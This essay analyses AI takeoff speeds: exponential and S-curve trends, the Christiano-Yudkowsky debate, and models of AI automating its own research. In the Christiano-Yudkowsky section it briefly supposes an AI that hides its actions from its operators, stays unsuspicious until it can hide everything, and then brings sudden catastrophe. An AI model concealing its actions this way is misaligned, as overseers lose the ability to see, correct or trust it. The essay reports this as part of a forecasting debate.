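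The steam engine improved for a long time without causing the expected collapse in work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the owner of a coach service who in 1831 foresaw "annihilation" by the railways. He was right about some routes. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The economist Wassily Leontief later warned that workers could lose their jobs to machines as horses had. In 1982, with US unemployment above 10%, his warning seemed to be coming true, but unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since. People rarely quote Hemingway about changes that failed to arrive, so a list of cases that fit the line is weak evidence of how often steady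 progress ends in a sudden change.

The line also gives no date, so people can count a quiet period as evidence for it. Zhao's *step changes from steady progress* gives a sympathetic version of this reasoning. Zhao argues that while a machine is far behind, years of improvement hardly affect the results, and that it is a mistake to assume the remaining distance will take as long as the distance already covered. The Elo formula supports this. A chess program 800 points behind its opponent can expect to score about 1%, and one 600 points behind about 3%, so four years of progress at Jones's rate would barely change the program's results, though it would be clear from the ratings. Without a measure of that kind, flat results look the same whether a technology is about to break through or going nowhere.

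Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough can go on expecting it through any number of quiet years, unless they give at least a rough yearly chance of it happening. Suppose they think a technology has a 10% chance of breaking through in any given year. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, compared with 100% if the technology has stalled. Ten quiet years should therefore nearly triple their odds that it has stalled.

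### From a warning to a forecast

People who find the line useful can reply that a warning does not need a date. A homeowner buys fire insurance without knowing when a fire might happen. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), a mathematician who has used AI to prove new theorems asks how to protect what matters "before it gets irreversibly destroyed". That question is worth asking whether the danger is one year away or ten. Horse breeders also acted without a date, cutting back as prices fell, years before most farms could do without horses.

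This is a good reply when precautions are cheap. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and the breeders could compare the price of a horse with the cost of raising one. Someone with only the line cannot tell how much to spend on precautions or when to start. An English carter who sold his horses in 1831 because of the coach owner's warning would have missed decades of growing demand.

A testable version of the line would specify a measure of capability, its rate of progress, a threshold, an effect and a deadline. Chess had most of these. A program rated 600 points below a player and gaining 50 a year should draw level in 12 years, and anyone could have checked its rating along the way. OpenAI's figures for its own agents allow a similar forecast. If the log-odds of unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours keep rising as they did between March and October 2026, the success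 rate will reach 80% around September 2027 and 90% in early 2028. Someone could predict that this will happen, that the company's hiring of junior researchers will hardly change until the success rate passes 80%, and that hiring will fall by half within a year after that. "Gradually" would be wrong if the success rate stalled or leapt far above its trend, and "suddenly" would be wrong if hiring declined evenly from now on or had not fallen by the end of 2028.

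## Does the line describe a fast takeoff or a slow one?

People often take Hemingway's line to describe exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. The usual illustration is a pond whose water lilies double in area every day and cover the whole surface on day 30. They cover half of it on day 29, about 3% on day 25 and about 0.1% on day 20. Someone who walks past once a week would find less than 1% of the pond covered on day 23 and the whole pond covered a week later.

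The lilies' growth has no point where it turns sudden, because their doubling time never changes. The sudden ending comes from the fixed size of the pond, which the lilies fill on day 30. In a pond a thousand times as large, the same lilies would cover 0.1% of the water on day 30 and fill it around day 40. Anyone who expects exponential progress in AI to end suddenly therefore has to say what fixed limit corresponds to the pond, such as the amount of programming that companies want done.

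People misjudge exponential growth even when they can see the figures. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed participants a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the answer was roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. So a person can follow AI closely, know that it is improving exponentially, and still be surprised.

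### Straight lines, curves and S-curves

The choice of axis can make the same progress look steady or explosive. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models without that kind of reasoning is 6 points a year. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares the two measures after taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the time-horizon curve roughly straight as well. If horizons double every 131 days, one doubling corresponds to about 5 points on the index.

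Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. The score on the index rose from 150 to 155, about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from just under 5 hours to about 12, a larger gain in hours than AI had made in its entire previous history.

Neither axis is inherently the right one. Twelve hours is more than twice five hours, but that doesn't make the newer model more than twice as capable. The index has a similar problem, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model Epoch uses to combine the benchmarks.

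Growth might also be S-shaped, with a fast middle and a slow end. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning improve at separate rates, which predicts a slowdown in the near future. They aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they have a point. A standard S-curve at 1% of its ceiling grows 99% as fast as a pure exponential, so it is very hard to estimate the ceiling from early data.

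But it is a strong claim that the midpoint has already passed. A standard S-curve reaches its midpoint at half its ceiling, so it cannot double after that. The time horizon, measured in hours, more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so it cannot be following a standard S-curve that had passed its midpoint by November 2025. An S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon could still be flattening, but the index shows no sign of flattening. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about six points above what Fable 5's June score would project at a rate of 14 points a year.

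The writer Gwern Branwen offers a way to reconcile the two readings in a comment reproduced in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Gwern thinks progress consists of stacked S-curves, so a smooth trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding the next S-curve. Reasoning models appear to be one of these S-curves.

### Speed and continuity

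In debates about AI, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its speed is how long that takes. Its continuity is a separate matter, and depends on whether progress includes a discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. The lilies grow continuously, yet they cover the last 97% of the pond in five days. AI could also make one great leap and then need decades to get much further, which would be discontinuous but slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* keeps the two apart for this reason, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually says only "slow". Speed can be measured in capability or in impact, as in a presentation called *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

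Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed judging takeoff speed by economic impact in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He expects a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output.

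AI can improve equally smoothly whether it passes or fails this test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and points out that AI's part may be too small to notice until shortly before it dominates. A reader's reply gives an example in which AI's output triples every year. Suppose everything else produces 100 units a year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was 101. With a little ordinary growth in the rest of the economy, the total therefore doubled over those four years, before the first one-year doubling, as Christiano expects.

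If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from 12.5 to 125. In the four years before that, the total rises by only about an eighth, plus ordinary growth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although AI's output grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly less powerful one, which will already be useful enough to transform the economy. Companies have a strong incentive to find easy changes that would make their AI much more useful, so few should remain that could produce a sudden jump. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay.

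Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects almost the opposite sequence. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and a conversation between the two, he says he mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year and then everybody to die within seconds. He agrees that powerful AI will have precursors but doubts that they will have much effect. The nuclear piles that physicists built before the first self-sustaining chain reaction produced hardly any power. An AI that can drive may wait years for permission to use public roads. An AI that could hide most, but not all, of its actions from its operators would have a reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything.

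Economic statistics might therefore give no warning even if the underlying ability rose smoothly. Yudkowsky also expects jumps in ability itself, and his best-known example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so small changes could still improve those skills enormously, whereas AI companies are working directly on usefulness. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then adds one and goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions.

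Yudkowsky replies that this gives a reason why AI might develop differently, but no evidence that it will develop smoothly. Evolution shaped human brains for making hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains can also design nuclear reactors. He takes this to show that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. The example does show that such changes are possible, but it is little evidence of whether AI developers will come across one all at once, after years of deliberately looking for anything that makes their systems more general.

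The two men had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on, because both expect the economy to grow at its usual rate until close to the end. They eventually bet on how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely to happen early. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, but fast progress in mathematics is compatible with either man's view of the economy.

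### Are large jumps likely?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that large jumps in general ability are unlikely. Thousands of researchers are working on AI, and their work is divided among many smaller problems. If an AI needs solutions to all of them, the remaining problems will still limit its ability after a breakthrough on one. If the solutions can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and the good and bad surprises partly cancel out.

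Shah and colleagues also cite evidence from existing models. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into that model. On individual tasks, most of the reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately tricky reasoning test, and each jump followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power. They concede that measures that make a jump look smooth may be easy to find only after the jump.

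*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the opposing case. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron releases, on average, slightly fewer than one further neutron, and runs away if each releases slightly more, even though adding a little uranium moves that average smoothly past one. The site argues that something similar may have happened with brains, since the main anatomical difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's is that ours is three or four times larger.

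Language models grew by much more than that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about a thousandfold by the site's unofficial estimate, without any comparable break from the trend, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause a jump. According to the site, nobody knows whether the missing piece is long-term memory or something else, or how close AI is to having it. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for a jump, but it doesn't make one likely.

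Shah and colleagues consider thresholds the most compelling argument for future jumps. Their example is having a model write out its reasoning step by step, which improves results only in models above a certain size. But scores with this technique rise smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which they overtake scores without it.

Their argument also allows for a sudden change over time. They expect ability to rise smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but they do not claim that it will rise smoothly from year to year. If AI began to do the research, research effort could multiply within months. Progress could then far exceed its earlier yearly trend and still be consistent with the amount of effort.

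### When AI does the research

This possibility leads to a third view of takeoff, in which progress is gradual until AI can do AI research, and then a feedback loop makes it fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes how AI's share of the work might rise from 1% to 2%, 5%, 50% and eventually 100%. Shah and colleagues report that the researcher Tom Davidson's model gives a median of three years between AI that can do 20% of human mental work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do nearly all of it.

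The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this with r, the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total research done so far doubles. Capacity doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much mental work.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labor is available to do it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

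| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Time to reach 16 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 15 years |

If r is 2, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings there are, so the formula gives unlimited capacity by then. In reality, r would fall as software approached physical limits. If r is 0.5, capacity grows by the same amount every year. Capacity doesn't jump in any of these cases, so a takeoff through this loop could be very fast and still continuous.

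The comparison with a nuclear reaction is also weaker in this model, because progress doesn't die out when r is below 1, and values slightly above and below 1 give similar results for a long time. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, software reaches 32 times its original capacity after 70 months when r is 0.9 and after 53 months when r is 1.1. Progress can still be rapid with r below 1 if it starts fast. In one of Forethought's examples, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, capacity grows about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year.

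Forethought's best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4, but the evidence is thin. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Computer chess has the best data, and Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for it, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin.

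All these figures come from years when computing power was growing, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more machines for experiments. To account for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2, which covers every row of the table. But it argues that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

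Training is another bottleneck, because a new model can take months to train. Forethought thinks this would delay the loop without stopping it. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could complete a training run ten times larger in a third of the time. That works only if efficiency keeps improving fast enough to allow both the larger size and the shorter time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how long partial automation of AI research would last before full automation. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the gap could be a month, or even an hour. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on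 ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even so, it suggests that partial automation has already lasted for months, as Christiano expected, though AI's share of the work is rising very quickly.

A share of 26% doesn't yet speed research up much. If Claude's part took no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. By the same calculation, it would go twice as fast at 50%, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as AI took over the last few tasks, which may also be the hardest to automate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, calls AI's role in AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It suggests that governments revise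 any plans based on slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. AI companies are best placed to track the figure, but they have competitive reasons to keep it private.
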